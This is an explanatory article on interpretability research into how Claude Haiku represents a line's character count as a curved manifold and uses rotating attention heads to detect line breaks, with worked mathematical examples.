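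*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), by another group, offers some support. It examines how a model gets from "large" to its opposite, "small". Five query–key pairs accounted for 80 percent of the attribution between the two, and the features behind those pairs were consistent with Kamath and colleagues' results on a similar prompt.

### What the feature pairs leave out

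QK attributions explain a position's score, but its share of attention also depends on the scores of all other positions, because softmax normalizes across them. The newline in the table scores 6.5. If the only other position scores 3, the newline gets 97 percent of the attention, but if that position scores 8, the newline gets 18 percent with the same feature pairs. Kamath and colleagues can also compute the pairs for the other positions, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

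Feature pairs can also miss the effect of position. Many models use *rotary embeddings*, which rotate the queries and keys according to token position, so the attention score also depends on information that is not in the residual stream. In wrapped text, successive lines have similar lengths, so their newlines should have similar width features. The feature pairs alone then don't explain why a head would attend to the most recent newline rather than the one before it.

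The attention score also includes error terms, which nobody can interpret. In a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attend to the right option because of "correct answer" features, but they could not trace how the model had computed those features because error nodes hid the inputs.

Each attribution graph covers one prompt. In a review of circuit tracing, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from several organisations describe these graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

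One attention head from the line-break work helps measure line width by attending from one newline to the previous one. Using *HeadVis*, a tool for browsing what attention heads do across many texts, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that this head also does two unrelated jobs. It connects the pieces of long words and the two parts of a year, such as the "1" and "776" of 1776. For individual years, the QK attributions pair a feature for the last three digits with a feature for "1", which suggests a rule for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Neither the attributions nor the attention patterns had shown any sign of this limit.

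### The first boundary head

When Gurnee and colleagues first computed an attribution graph for line breaking, it had several edges to newline-predicting features, some from features on the previous newline and others from that newline's embedding. They then used QK attributions to find out why the model attended to the previous newline. The top key feature was active when the previous line had been 40–60 characters long, and the top query feature was active when the current character count was 35–50.

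These labels fit the aluminum prompt, where the previous line has 47 characters and the count at "called" is 42. The head attends to the newline because this count pairs with this width, so at least part of the comparison happens in the attention score. The original graph could not have shown this. QK attributions, a feature-based method, located the comparison before the team had found any curves.

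From the graph, the team also identified the first *boundary head*, a head that attends to the previous newline when the current line is close to its limit. This head activates boundary-detecting features. The team later explained that it works at many line widths by rotating one set of directions to line up with another.

Gurnee and colleagues give this explanation in a few sentences and don't say how much of the score the top pair accounted for. Their causal experiments change whole subspaces, so they don't test this pair alone. Kamath and colleagues ran that kind of test on the Aunt Sally prompt. When they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" from the scores of selected heads, Haiku went back to predicting generic names for aunts.

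The team may also have been lucky that single heads were interpretable here. Jermyn and colleagues found signs that models often spread one attention behaviour over several heads. When they limited each feature in a multi-token transcoder to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. If no single boundary head had been interpretable, a list of one head's feature pairs might have been of little use. Luger and colleagues note that each line-breaking head is interpretable on its own, even though the heads work together.

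### Why the team suspected a continuous quantity

The top pair is too coarse to determine where to break a line. A width of 40–60 and a count of 35–50 could mean that 25 characters remain, or that the line is already 10 characters too long. If each feature were either on or off, this pair could not distinguish 9 remaining characters from 10. In the aluminum prompt, that difference determines whether "aluminum" and its full stop fit.

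But several count features were often active at once, at different strengths. As the count rises, one feature might fall from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.3 while the next rises from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9. The two strengths together give much more information about the count than either label does. Most features don't have neighbours like this. When a feature for Texas becomes less active, we don't expect the feature for any particular other state to become more active. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that the dictionary had divided up a single quantity that varies smoothly, which would explain why the count features fade into one another.

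The same idea would make the head simpler to describe. With ten count features and ten width features, there are a hundred weights to list. If each count feature has its highest weights with widths slightly above it, a single rule can replace the list: the head attends to the newline when the line width is slightly larger than the count. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for such structure more directly. It splits the space in which a head compares queries and keys into a few low-dimensional parts, where scores are high when the query and key align.

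Overlapping features were only weak evidence that a continuous quantity connected them. The acronym graph also had three features active on the word "digital", and no such quantity connected those. But the count features came in an order, so the team could check whether the model's activations followed the same order at every count, including counts between the peaks of two features.

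## From separate count features to one curve

The attribution graph had shown two count features on "called". To find the others, Gurnee and colleagues returned to their synthetic dataset and plotted the average activity of every feature in the dictionary against the line character count. A count feature's plot has a hump, whereas the plot for a feature representing the word "digital" should be roughly flat, since the word can appear anywhere in a line. Ten features stood out because their humps were smooth and their activity differed a lot between counts.

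### Ten overlapping humps

The ten humps follow one another along the line, each rising as the previous one fades, so two features are active at most counts. Later humps are also wider. Gurnee and colleagues call this widening *dilation* and point out that it is common in how people and animals perceive numbers (3 and 6 are easier to tell apart than 103 and 106). They also compare the features to place cells, neurons in a mammal's brain that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. If the widths of the humps reflect how precisely Haiku represents the count, its estimate of its position should be less precise late in a long line.

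Researchers had seen similar families before. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Chris Olah and Josh Batson discuss a vision model in which about ten neurons each respond to curves in a certain range of orientations. In principle, two neurons could represent the orientation, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine. Olah and Batson used a toy network to study why a model might use more. They speculated that "emergent discretization", the splitting of a continuous quantity into separate units, may be what researchers mean by features. They called the results extremely preliminary.

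Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) gave examples from language models in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. One is that the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in GPT-2 small, in almost perfect chronological order. The three researchers conjectured that a sparse dictionary trained on such a curve would learn features that trace it. The ten count features look like a case of this, but the team studying Haiku had to find the curve to confirm it.

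### Why two or three neighbours are enough

One count feature on its own is ambiguous. An activity of 0.7 could mean that the count is a little below or above the feature's peak, or that it is right at the peak but the signal is weak at this token. The activity of the neighbouring features distinguishes these cases.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Feature A peaks at a count of 40 and feature B at 50. Between the two peaks, their activities are

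A = cos t and B = sin t

where t grows from 0° at a count of 40 to 90° at a count of 50. A count of 42 corresponds to t = 18°, so A is 0.95 and B is 0.31. The ratio B/A is the tangent of t, which gives 18° again and therefore a count of 42. If the whole signal were half as strong, both activities would halve, but the ratio would stay the same. At a count of 38, A might also be 0.95, but then the feature before A would be active instead of B.

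The dictionary rebuilds this part of the activation vector as

(cos t) d_A + (sin t) d_B

where d_A and d_B are the directions of the two features. If these have length 1 and are at right angles, the rebuilt vector sweeps out a quarter of a circle as the count goes from 40 to 50. If the activities changed in a straight line instead, from 1 to 0 and from 0 to 1, the rebuilt vector would cut straight across from d_A to d_B. Halfway along, its length would have dropped to 0.71. Gurnee and colleagues saw that the real activities rise and fall like sine waves, so they expected the dictionary to be rebuilding a curve. (The directions of neighbouring count features aren't actually at right angles, so the real arcs are not exactly circular.)

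There is also a simple argument against a straight line. A feature's activity depends on w·x, the inner product of its weights w with the residual stream x, and a threshold. If the averages for different counts lay on a straight line, we could write x(c) = x₀ + c v, and then

w·x(c) = w·x₀ + c (w·v)

If the averages lay on a straight line, a feature's input would either keep rising or keep falling as the character count c grows. Such a feature could become active at a count of 35 and stay active for the rest of the line of text, but it couldn't switch off again at 55. The count features do switch off, so the averages they respond to must curve.

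### The averages for 150 counts

The features alone can't establish the shape, because a dictionary with ten count directions can only rebuild a path between those ten directions. The team therefore examined the residual stream directly, averaging it after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and running PCA on the 150 averages.

The first six components captured 95 percent of the variance. One component would have been enough if the averages had been on a straight line, and it would have taken 142 to reach 95 percent if each count had its own direction at right angles to the others. Gurnee and colleagues call these six dimensions the *character count subspace*. The averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix in the first three dimensions and has a more complicated twist in the other three.

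Gurnee and colleagues then rebuilt the residual stream at each token from the ten count features alone and averaged the results in the same way. The rebuilt curve runs close to the real one, with slight kinks near the directions of the ten features. The kinks make sense if each stretch of the curve comes from two or three neighbouring features. At the peak of one feature, its neighbour on one side stops contributing and its neighbour on the other side starts, so the curve changes direction. They compare the result to a spline, which approximates a smooth curve by joining a few simple pieces.

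This is good evidence that the features and the curve describe the same thing, because the dictionary was trained without character counts and the averages were calculated without the dictionary. The two methods are not completely independent, though, because the team chose the ten features by plotting them against the count. The 95 percent also applies only to differences between averages. Individual tokens are scattered around the curve, which is one reason probes for the exact count are typically off by about 5 characters.

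The far end of the curve also needs care, because the averages for the highest counts include whatever the model represents about wide documents and approaching line ends. In the synthetic dataset, a count of 148 can occur only in text wrapped at 150, right at the end of a line, while a count of 20 occurs at almost every width and at all distances from the limit. This overlap matters less for the aluminum prompt, where the count is 42.

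### What the linear probe missed

The linear probe fitted after layer 1 reached an R² of 0.985, but this doesn't show that the representation is a straight line, because a clearly curved one can score just as high. For example, if 150 counts are spaced evenly along a half circle, a linear regression that predicts the count from the two coordinates also has an R² of 0.985. It uses the coordinate along the diameter, which increases with every count. The exact match with Haiku's figure is a coincidence.

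The probe's output doesn't show how the curve bends in other directions. On the half circle, the last two counts are as far apart as any other neighbouring counts, but along the diameter they are nearly a hundred times closer together than two neighbouring counts in the middle. A researcher who saw only the probe's output would conclude that the model barely distinguishes 149 from 150.

If all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, an R² of 0.985 would still leave a typical error of about 5 characters, which is too large for the aluminum prompt.

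Other curves in language models give the same false impression. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) studied vectors for historical years whose main components all rise and fall like waves. Linear probes could still recover the year, because a suitable sum of waves comes close to a straight line over a limited range. Probes given more components could resolve finer differences in time.

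Modell and colleagues suggest why a model might use more dimensions than a probe needs. Suppose a quantity z lies between 0 and 1. If later layers needed only z, a simple arc would be enough. But if they also need z² or z³, and can only take weighted sums of the vector's components, the representation has to supply those powers in extra dimensions. The curve then bends through more of the space, but z is as easy to read as before. In line breaking, a later component might need to detect whether the count is near 42, which it couldn't do with a weighted sum if the counts lay along a straight line.

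### Ringing

The next clue was the similarity between the vectors for different counts. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The vector for 42 is very similar to the one for 43 and steadily less similar to those for higher counts, until the similarity becomes negative. At still higher counts, it becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this *ringing*, the signal-processing term for the wobble that follows a sharp peak.

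The pattern appears in the 150 averages, the weights of the classification probes and the directions of the ten count features. In a plot of the probes' responses, it shows up as two faint bands on either side of the main diagonal. Each probe responds a little to certain counts well away from its own, and less to those in between.

Ringing could look like a defect of the model or of the probes. Gurnee and colleagues show that it follows from fitting many values into few dimensions, with a simplified example in which the counts go around a circle, so that there are no ends to worry about. Ideally, each count's vector would be similar to those of its close neighbours and at right angles to all the others. We can write these ideal similarities as a matrix X with entries

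X_ij = f(i − j)

where f has a narrow peak at 0 and is zero further out. Each row of X is the row above it shifted by one place, which makes X a *circulant* matrix.

Vectors with exactly these similarities exist in 150 dimensions, but if only k dimensions are available, the closest match by squared error comes from keeping the k eigenvectors of X with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a pattern across the 150 counts that X only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For a circulant matrix, these patterns are sine and cosine waves that fit a whole number of times around the circle. The eigenvalues are the Fourier coefficients of f, which are the amounts of each wave needed to build f.

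For a smooth, narrow peak, the fast waves have the smallest coefficients, so they are dropped. The fast waves sharpen the peak and cancel the slow waves everywhere else, so dropping them broadens the peak and leaves ripples in the surroundings, which should be flat.

Gurnee and colleagues keep five dimensions in their example. These are a constant, a sine and a cosine that go around once, and a sine and a cosine that go around twice. If f is narrow enough, the five eigenvalues are nearly equal, and the similarity of two counts becomes roughly

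s(δ) = (1 + 2 cos δ + 2 cos 2δ) / 5

where δ is the angle between them on the circle. With 150 counts, each step is 2.4°, which gives these values:

| Difference between the counts | Similarity in 150 dimensions | Similarity in 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 0 | 0.20 |

The last column has the broad peak, the negative stretch and the partial recovery that the team saw in Haiku.

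In the same example, the bends give the model more separation between neighbouring counts without longer vectors. With vectors of length 1, neighbouring counts are 0.059 apart on the five-dimensional curve, compared with 0.042 on a plain circle, because the curve goes around twice in two of the dimensions. More dimensions and faster waves would separate them further, again without longer vectors.

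A straight line, however long, gives the 150 counts less room than the five-dimensional curve does. Once the model rescales its vectors to unit length, the line covers at most half a turn. That is an arc of length 3.14, or about 0.021 for each count, while the five-dimensional curve has a length of 8.9.

Olah had suspected something like this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He noted that nearby points on a feature manifold are almost parallel, so a model that has to distinguish them may bend the manifold more than its basic shape requires. He also warned against dismissing the later principal components as noise when the first few give a clean picture. In Haiku, a plot of only the first three components would omit the more complicated twist in the other three.

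Real counts run along a line with two ends rather than around a circle, and their features widen, so the circulant example can't fit exactly. To measure the mismatch, Gurnee and colleagues compared Fourier waves with the same number of principal components, which by definition explain the most variance in the averages. The Fourier waves explained at most 10 percent less of the variance. They also compared probes trained after each of the first four layers. From layer to layer, the peaks became narrower and the rings higher, as the example predicts for a curve that bends more sharply.

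A simulation produced the same shape without using eigenvectors. The team placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, let each attract its six nearest neighbours on either side, and let all other pairs repel. The points settled into a rippled curve with two rings. When the researchers reduced the space to three dimensions, the curve looked like the seam of a baseball. Modell and colleagues' curves for colours, dates and years have a similar shape.

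Gurnee and colleagues call such rippled curves optimal, which is true for the similarities they chose and the way they measured the error. The simulation can also get stuck in worse arrangements. The two examples show that we should expect ripples when a model packs many ordered values into a few dimensions, so the ringing needs no special explanation. They don't show that training pushed Haiku towards this particular optimum.

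Karkada and colleagues instead derive ripples from the statistics of text. They prove that if how often two years appear near each other depends only on the number of years between them, a simple word-embedding model learns vectors that vary as sine and cosine waves, and the faster waves are the ripples. The mathematics is closely related to that of the circulant matrix, because in both cases the similarity of two items depends only on the distance between them. But the theory explains the curve for years more directly than the curve for character counts, because a line character count of 42 isn't a word that appears near other words, and the model has to compute it.

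### Changing the count inside the model

The results so far describe only how the activations are laid out. To test whether Haiku uses the count subspace, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the first k principal components of the 150 averages at a single early layer, and compared this with ablating a random subspace of the same size. Removing the count subspace had a large effect only before newlines.

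Ablating a subspace can also remove other features that share its dimensions. The team considers this less of a problem here because the count subspace is active almost all the time. Features can share dimensions fairly safely if they are rarely active together, but nearly every token has a position in its line, so anything else stored in these dimensions would constantly interfere with the count. The ablation's small effect on other tokens also supports this view, since removing a subspace that held information about, say, grammar or topic should have harmed the prediction of ordinary words.

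Ablation shows that the subspace matters for line breaks, but it cannot show that a particular place on the curve stands for a particular count. For this the team used the aluminum prompt and replaced the average for the real count, 42, with the average for another count c, trying many values of c. They changed three neighbouring early layers, and they changed the last two tokens, "also" and "called", because the attribution graph had position features on both. They always gave "also" a count 6 lower than "called", so that the two would agree. (The real gap is 7 with the space, but an error of one character is small compared with the model's own.)

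If the substitution works, a low enough count should make Haiku write "aluminum" instead of a newline. The team ran this test twice, once with the complete averages and once with only the part that lies in the six-dimensional subspace. Substituting only that part was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. This matters because a complete average could also bring in other things that tend to go with a count of 30, and most of these lie outside the six dimensions. However, the experiment used only one prompt and needed changes at three layers and two tokens.

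These tests don't favour the curve over the ten features. The ten features reconstruct the same averages, so moving from the average for 42 to the average for 30 also turns some count features down and others up. We could therefore describe the experiment as switching features and predict the same outcome. The substituted averages all lie on the curve, so the tests don't show what the model does with a point off it. At this stage, the curve mostly makes the description simpler, replacing ten activities with one number and one shape. Its clearest advantage comes in the next step, when the boundary heads compare the count with the line width.

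### Could a larger dictionary cut the curve more finely?

If ten features divide up a smooth curve, the number ten may be arbitrary. A larger dictionary might divide the same curve into 20 features, or 1,000, and we would learn little about the model from any particular set.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) raised a more serious version of this worry in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They trained sparse autoencoders, a common type of sparse dictionary, on points from a circle. Autoencoders with more features divided the circle into shorter arcs. Each further division lowered the training loss a little, and the gains continued for dozens of features.

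This could do harm because a dictionary has a limited number of features to hand out. In their model, the total loss is

Σ p_i L_i(n_i)

where p_i is how often the i-th concept occurs, n_i is the number of dictionary features spent on it, and L_i is the loss that remains. With invented numbers, suppose a curve is present at one token in ten, and one more cut lowers its loss by 0.001. The average gain is 0.0001. A rare concept that occurs at one token in 100,000 might have its loss lowered by 0.9, but the average gain is only 0.000009. The dictionary does better by cutting the curve again and never learning the rare concept.

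Whether this happens on a large scale depends on two rates. Suppose p_i falls in proportion to i^−(1+α) as concepts get rarer, and the loss on a curve falls in proportion to n^−β, where n is the number of dictionary features used for that curve. If β is smaller than α, most of the features in a large dictionary go to the curves. In one simulation with a single such curve, a dictionary with 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts.

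Michaud and colleagues reported evidence that real dictionaries do not behave this way. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, which they consider more realistic, the autoencoders levelled off at about two features per dimension instead of cutting ever more finely. Very fine cutting should also produce many features that point in almost the same direction, and they found few of these in dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

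The team tested the objection directly by comparing the count features from three dictionaries of different sizes. The humps covered very similar ranges in all three and widened in the same way, and the feature directions showed the same ringing. If larger dictionaries simply cut the curve into more pieces, the humps should have become narrower. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this division of the curve is "in some sense canonical". They suggest that the start of the line anchors it, since no count can be lower than the first few characters.

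This is a good answer for the dictionaries they tried, but they tried only three sizes, and a much larger one might divide the curve more finely. The anchor is also a hypothesis that they didn't test. The two-features-per-dimension rule may not apply here, although it would give about 12 features for a six-dimensional curve, which is close to ten. Michaud and colleagues found that those features seemed to act as coordinate axes in their experiments, which is a different arrangement from a row of overlapping humps, and they said they didn't know how ripples would affect their results.

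The tidy pattern also doesn't appear on every curve. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and found that they generally spread a curve, quite redundantly, over more features than its dimensions require. When representing calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some features that responded to the last digit, and so became active once every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. The row of ten neat humps may therefore be partly due to the character count itself, which has no digits or decades.

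The count features are also less neat than they look in the main plots. Gurnee and colleagues found some *feature splitting*, where a dictionary has several features although one would seem to be enough. Three of their features are active over the same stretch, from about 20 to 45 characters into the line. One is active at all line widths, another is more active in wide documents, and the third is more active near the end of the line. Modell and colleagues had conjectured that dictionaries often split features because they are tracing a curve. That would produce features for different stretches of the curve, but these three cover the same stretch and differ in how they depend on line width. A curve for the character count alone can't represent that difference, because a count of 40 is the same point on it whether the line ends at 45 or at 150.

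## Comparing position with line width by rotation

After 42 characters, a 50-character line is almost full, but a 100-character line is less than half full. The model therefore can't determine from the count curve alone whether the line is about to end. The boundary head compares the count with the line width. Gurnee and colleagues first noticed this head through its feature pairs, and once they had the curve, they could examine how its weights transform all the counts together.

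### A second curve on the newline tokens

The width features on the newline tokens overlap and tile a curve, as the count features do. Each one actually measures the length of the line that just ended, which is often a little shorter than the line width. In the aluminum prompt, the lines before the newlines are 49 and 47 characters long, although the width is 50. This difference matters when the model has to combine several lines, but we can ignore it when explaining how a head compares two lengths.

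Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for each line width up to 150, as they had for the count. Each probe has a weight vector, so they now had two sets of 150 vectors, one for each curve. A probe's vector is the direction that best picks out one value, which isn't quite the same as the model's average activation for that value. For the count, though, the probe vectors and average activations show the same pattern of similarities, so the probes are a reasonable substitute for the averages.

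In the residual stream, the vectors on the two curves point in mostly different directions. A count vector is most similar to the vector for the same width, but even then Gurnee and colleagues found a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees. This separation probably helps the model distinguish the two quantities, but it also prevents a head from comparing them directly. The head has to map both into a common space, which the matrices W_Q and W_K do for any query and key.

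### Turning one curve to meet the other

In a toy example of how this can work, the line character count i lies on a circle at 2° per character, and the line width k lies on a second circle with the same spacing. A count of 42 is then at 84°, a width of 50 at 100°, and a width of 100 at 200°.

W_K copies the circle of widths into the head's space without turning it. W_Q copies the circle of counts into the same space and turns it by 10°, the angle of 5 characters. This gives

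query = (cos 2°(i + 5), sin 2°(i + 5))

key = (cos 2°k, sin 2°k)

and their inner product is

score = cos 2°(i + 5) × cos 2°k + sin 2°(i + 5) × sin 2°k = cos(2°(i + 5 − k))

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when k = i + 5, so this head responds most strongly when 5 characters remain. Gurnee and colleagues call this distance ε and say that count i lines up with width i + ε. At the word "called", the rotation moves the count from 84° to 94°. The key for a width of 50 is 6° past that, which gives a score of about 0.995, while the key for a width of 100 is 106° past it, which gives about −0.28.

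The formula depends only on the difference between i and k, so the same head works at every width. The scores would be the same if W_K instead turned the widths back by 10°.

Now suppose the model stored each number along a single direction, so that the head could only multiply the count by the width:

| Count i | Width k | Characters remaining | Score with rotation | Product i × k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
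| 42 | 50 | 8 | 0.995 | 2,100 |
| 92 | 100 | 8 | 0.995 | 9,200 |
| 30 | 70 | 40 | 0.34 | 2,100 |
| 42 | 100 | 58 | −0.28 | 4,200 |

If the count stays at 42 and the width increases from 50 to 100, the product rises from 2,100 to 4,200, even though the boundary is much farther away. A product of 2,100 can also occur with either 8 or 40 characters remaining, so there is no threshold on the product at which the head could start to attend to the newline.

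Gurnee and colleagues' conclusion that a one-dimensional code can't support this comparison is a bit too strong, because a head can also add constants before it multiplies. With a query of i + 1,000 and a key of 1,000 − k, the score at a count of 42 is 989,900 for a width of 50 and 937,800 for a width of 100, so it is lower when the boundary is farther away. But the score keeps rising with the count, even past the end of the line. Such a head could roughly signal that the line is nearly full, but it couldn't respond most strongly at a chosen distance from the limit, as the boundary heads do. The one-dimensional code would also have the resolution problems that favour a curve.

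### Rotating a curve with ripples

Haiku's count curve is more complicated than a circle, and it isn't obvious that a matrix can slide such a curve along itself. A circle can turn in place and still cover the same outline, but Gurnee and colleagues note that most highly curved shapes do not allow such a movement. The rippled curve from their simulation doesn't allow it either.

A single matrix can move every point on the curve built from sine and cosine waves forward by the same number of characters. In the five-dimensional version, where each character corresponds to 2°, the matrix for a 5-character shift leaves the constant unchanged, rotates the waves that go around once by 10°, and rotates the waves that go around twice by 20°. Each point then lands exactly where the point 5 characters ahead of it was.

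Gurnee and colleagues prove this for any number of waves. In the full 150-dimensional version, they shift all coordinates by one place, which turns the vector for each count into the vector for the next. The ideal similarities depend only on how far apart two counts are, so the shift leaves the similarity matrix unchanged. The shift therefore maps the subspace of the strongest waves to itself and acts as a rotation there.

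The extra waves make the comparison sharper. With 30 characters remaining, the toy head scores 0.64 on the plain circle, which is high for a line with that much room, but only 0.39 on the five-dimensional curve. With 8 characters remaining, the score on the five-dimensional curve is still 0.99.

The drawback is ringing, which reappears in these scores as a second, lower rise at some larger distance. Gurnee and colleagues explain that softmax keeps it from doing much harm. If the newline scores 10 at the main peak and 2 on the second rise, while another token always scores 6, the newline gets 98 percent of the attention at the main peak and 2 percent on the second rise.

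Rotation can't map Haiku's curve exactly onto itself, because the curve has two ends and its later counts lie closer together. The closer spacing could also affect the offset. If counts are 2° apart early in the line and 1° apart late in it, a 10° turn corresponds to 5 characters early and 10 late. Gurnee and colleagues report each head's offset averaged over all line widths, so a head's best distance may well vary with the length of the line.

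### What the head's weights show

To test the idea on Haiku, the team multiplied the count probes by the boundary head's W_Q and the width probes by its W_K. The highest cosine similarity between the two sets rose from about 0.25 to almost 1, and each count now best matched a slightly larger width instead of the equal one. In plots of the first three principal components, for values from 40 to 150, the two curves are apart before the multiplication and lie along each other with a small shift after it.

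The researchers tested whether this alignment was a side effect of squeezing vectors into the head's smaller space, where they have less room to point in different directions. They passed the same probes through a randomly chosen head in the same layer and saw almost no structure. Although this was only one head, the result makes it much more likely that the alignment comes from what the boundary head learned.

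The team also compared three boundary heads. One aligns each count with an equal width, another with a larger width, and the third with a smaller width. Plots of the separate components show this as pairs of waves, in step for the first head and displaced to the left or right for the other two. The third head's best match would come only after the line had exceeded its limit, so in correctly wrapped text we would expect its attention to the newline to keep growing until the line ends.

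Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors, and the attention a newline receives also depends on what else the head could attend to. The weights alone therefore can't show how the head behaves on actual text. Gurnee and colleagues also measured the share of attention that each boundary head gives to the newline at different distances from the end of the line. The heads peaked at different distances, as the analysis of the weights had predicted. This agreement between the fixed weights and measurements on actual text is probably the best evidence for the rotation.

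It's easy to measure something else by mistake when looking for such a rotation. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, give each attention head a "twist score" based on the distances between the average vectors for different values of one quantity. The score is high if W_Q changes the pattern of these distances, so a pure rotation, which changes none of them, would score zero. A high score shows that the head distorts a curve, but not whether it lines that curve up with another one. They warn against reading too much into a high score, because some of their highest-scoring heads scrambled the order of the values. To find a comparison between two lengths, we have to look at the queries and keys together.

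Gurnee and colleagues point out that the same comparison can work with other separators, such as double newlines or the vertical bars in a table. The QK part finds the separator at the right distance, and the OV part copies its type.

### Why one boundary head is not enough

A head that responds most strongly at one distance responds equally to deviations of the same size on either side of it. Suppose the toy head has an offset of 11 characters. The match is off by 6 characters whether 5 or 17 characters remain. The head gives a score of 0.978 in both cases, although the word "aluminum" and its space would fit only with 17 remaining.

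More heads with other offsets remove the ambiguity. In the next table, each toy head's score is 100 times the cosine, and a competing token always scores 97.8. The entries are the share of attention that goes to the newline:

| Characters remaining | Head with ε = 5 | Head with ε = 11 | Head with ε = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| 11 | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 17 | 0% | 50% | 90% |

The middle column can't distinguish 5 from 17, but each row as a whole is different.

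Haiku has the same problem. Gurnee and colleagues found that one of its boundary heads, head 0, produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. They call the use of several heads "stereoscopic" because it resembles how two eyes judge depth from slightly different views. The heads tend to come in sets of about three, and several layers contain such sets, with similar relative offsets.

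There is a second reason why one head isn't enough, which has to do with the shape of its output. Let a be the share of attention on the newline, v the vector that the head copies from there, and w the vector it copies from everywhere else. If v and w stay fixed, the output is

a v + (1 − a) w

so as the line fills up, the output can only move along the straight line between w and v. It approaches v until the match is best, then turns back over the same points. That is how 5 and 17 characters remaining can end up in nearly the same place.

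After finding the first boundary head, the team predicted that there must be others, because a single head couldn't produce a sufficiently curved output, and then found them. This is stronger evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards, since the extra heads might not have existed.

### A curve for the characters remaining

To see what the heads produce together, Gurnee and colleagues trained another set of probes to detect each number of characters remaining below 40. They then plotted the outputs of three boundary heads in the first two principal components of the probes' space. These two components capture 92 percent of the variance, whereas the character count needed six dimensions to reach 95 percent. The remaining count needs fewer dimensions because its range is smaller, so the model has fewer values to distinguish.

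The output of each head is almost a straight line in this plot, and each head covers some distances better than others:

| Boundary head | Characters remaining where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0 to 10, and 15 to 20 |
| Head 1 | 10 to 20 |
| Head 2 | 5 to 15 |

Head 0's output changes little between 10 and 15 characters, as we would expect if it turns back there. The outputs of the other two heads change a lot in that range and compensate for this. The three outputs add up to a curve in two dimensions with evenly spaced points, so a later layer can distinguish 11 characters from 12 about as easily as 4 from 5.

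The boundary-detecting features from the attribution graph respond to these outputs, each over a different range of distances from the limit. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to boundary cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a certain distance from a wall.

### Changing the number of characters remaining

The researchers then repeated their ablation test on this two-dimensional subspace. As with the character count, removing the subspace had a large effect only when the next token was a newline. The subspace therefore seems to matter mainly for predicting line breaks.

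The researchers also repeated the substitution test at the end of the aluminum prompt, where 8 characters remained on the line. This time they replaced the average for 8 characters remaining with the average for another number, which let them raise or lower the newline's probability in a controlled way.

In the earlier test, the researchers changed the character count, and the boundary heads computed a new distance from it. In this test, they changed the distance directly, bypassing the comparison. The prediction changed even though the tokens, the width on the newline and the real count of 42 stayed the same. So the later layers must use the result of the comparison, at least in this prompt.

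Neither test interferes with the rotation. A more direct test would change the head's weights so that it turned the count curve by a different angle, then check whether the model broke its lines correspondingly earlier or later. Gurnee and colleagues don't report this test, or one that replaces the width on Haiku's newline tokens while leaving the count alone. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, ran a test similar to the second one on stored lengths in a Llama model. For Haiku, the evidence for the rotation comes from the head's weights and attention patterns, while the causal tests support the claims about the quantities before and after it.

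### How the model combines earlier lines

The largest gap in the account is how the model determines the line width. A boundary head compares the count with a value on a newline, but that newline may follow an unusually short line. If the model used only the previous line in the aluminum prompt, which has 47 characters, it would calculate that 5 characters remained at "called" instead of 8. It would still handle "aluminum" and "tin" correctly, but it would break the line before a word like "copper", which takes 7 characters with its space and would have fit.

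Lines fall short of the width by different amounts, so a slightly different rotation can't make up for the shortfall as it could if the amount were constant. In the Gettysburg example, the complete lines have 34, 40, 39 and 37 characters, so they fall short by 6, 0, 1 and 3.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Haiku might combine the lengths of several lines by taking the longest so far, or by keeping a moving average that gives more weight to recent lines. In the Gettysburg example, the longest line gives the correct width of 40 from the second line onwards. An average that gives half its weight to the newest line gives 34, 37, 38 and 37.5, which are all too low. Averages tend to underestimate the width because correctly wrapped lines can be shorter than the width but never longer.

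The moving average handles an unusually long line better than the maximum does. Suppose a text wrapped at 50 characters includes an 80-character web address on its own line. A model that relied on the longest line would treat the width as 80 from then on. The moving average would jump from 50 to 65, then fall to about 54 after two more full lines.

Attention could in principle produce either kind of estimate. If a head's scores depended on how recent a newline was, its output would be something like a moving average. If they rose with the length of the line, the longest lines would get most of the weight. In the Gettysburg example, scores equal to the four line lengths would give a weighted average of 39.6, which is close to the maximum. (This treats the lengths as plain numbers, although Haiku stores them on a curve.)

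Like the feature pairs, the rotation doesn't explain why a boundary head would attend to the most recent newline. The head might divide its attention among several newlines, or an earlier head might already have combined their widths, and the rotation doesn't show which of these happens. Gurnee and colleagues also leave open how Haiku handles documents whose line width changes and how it accounts for uncertainty in its own count.

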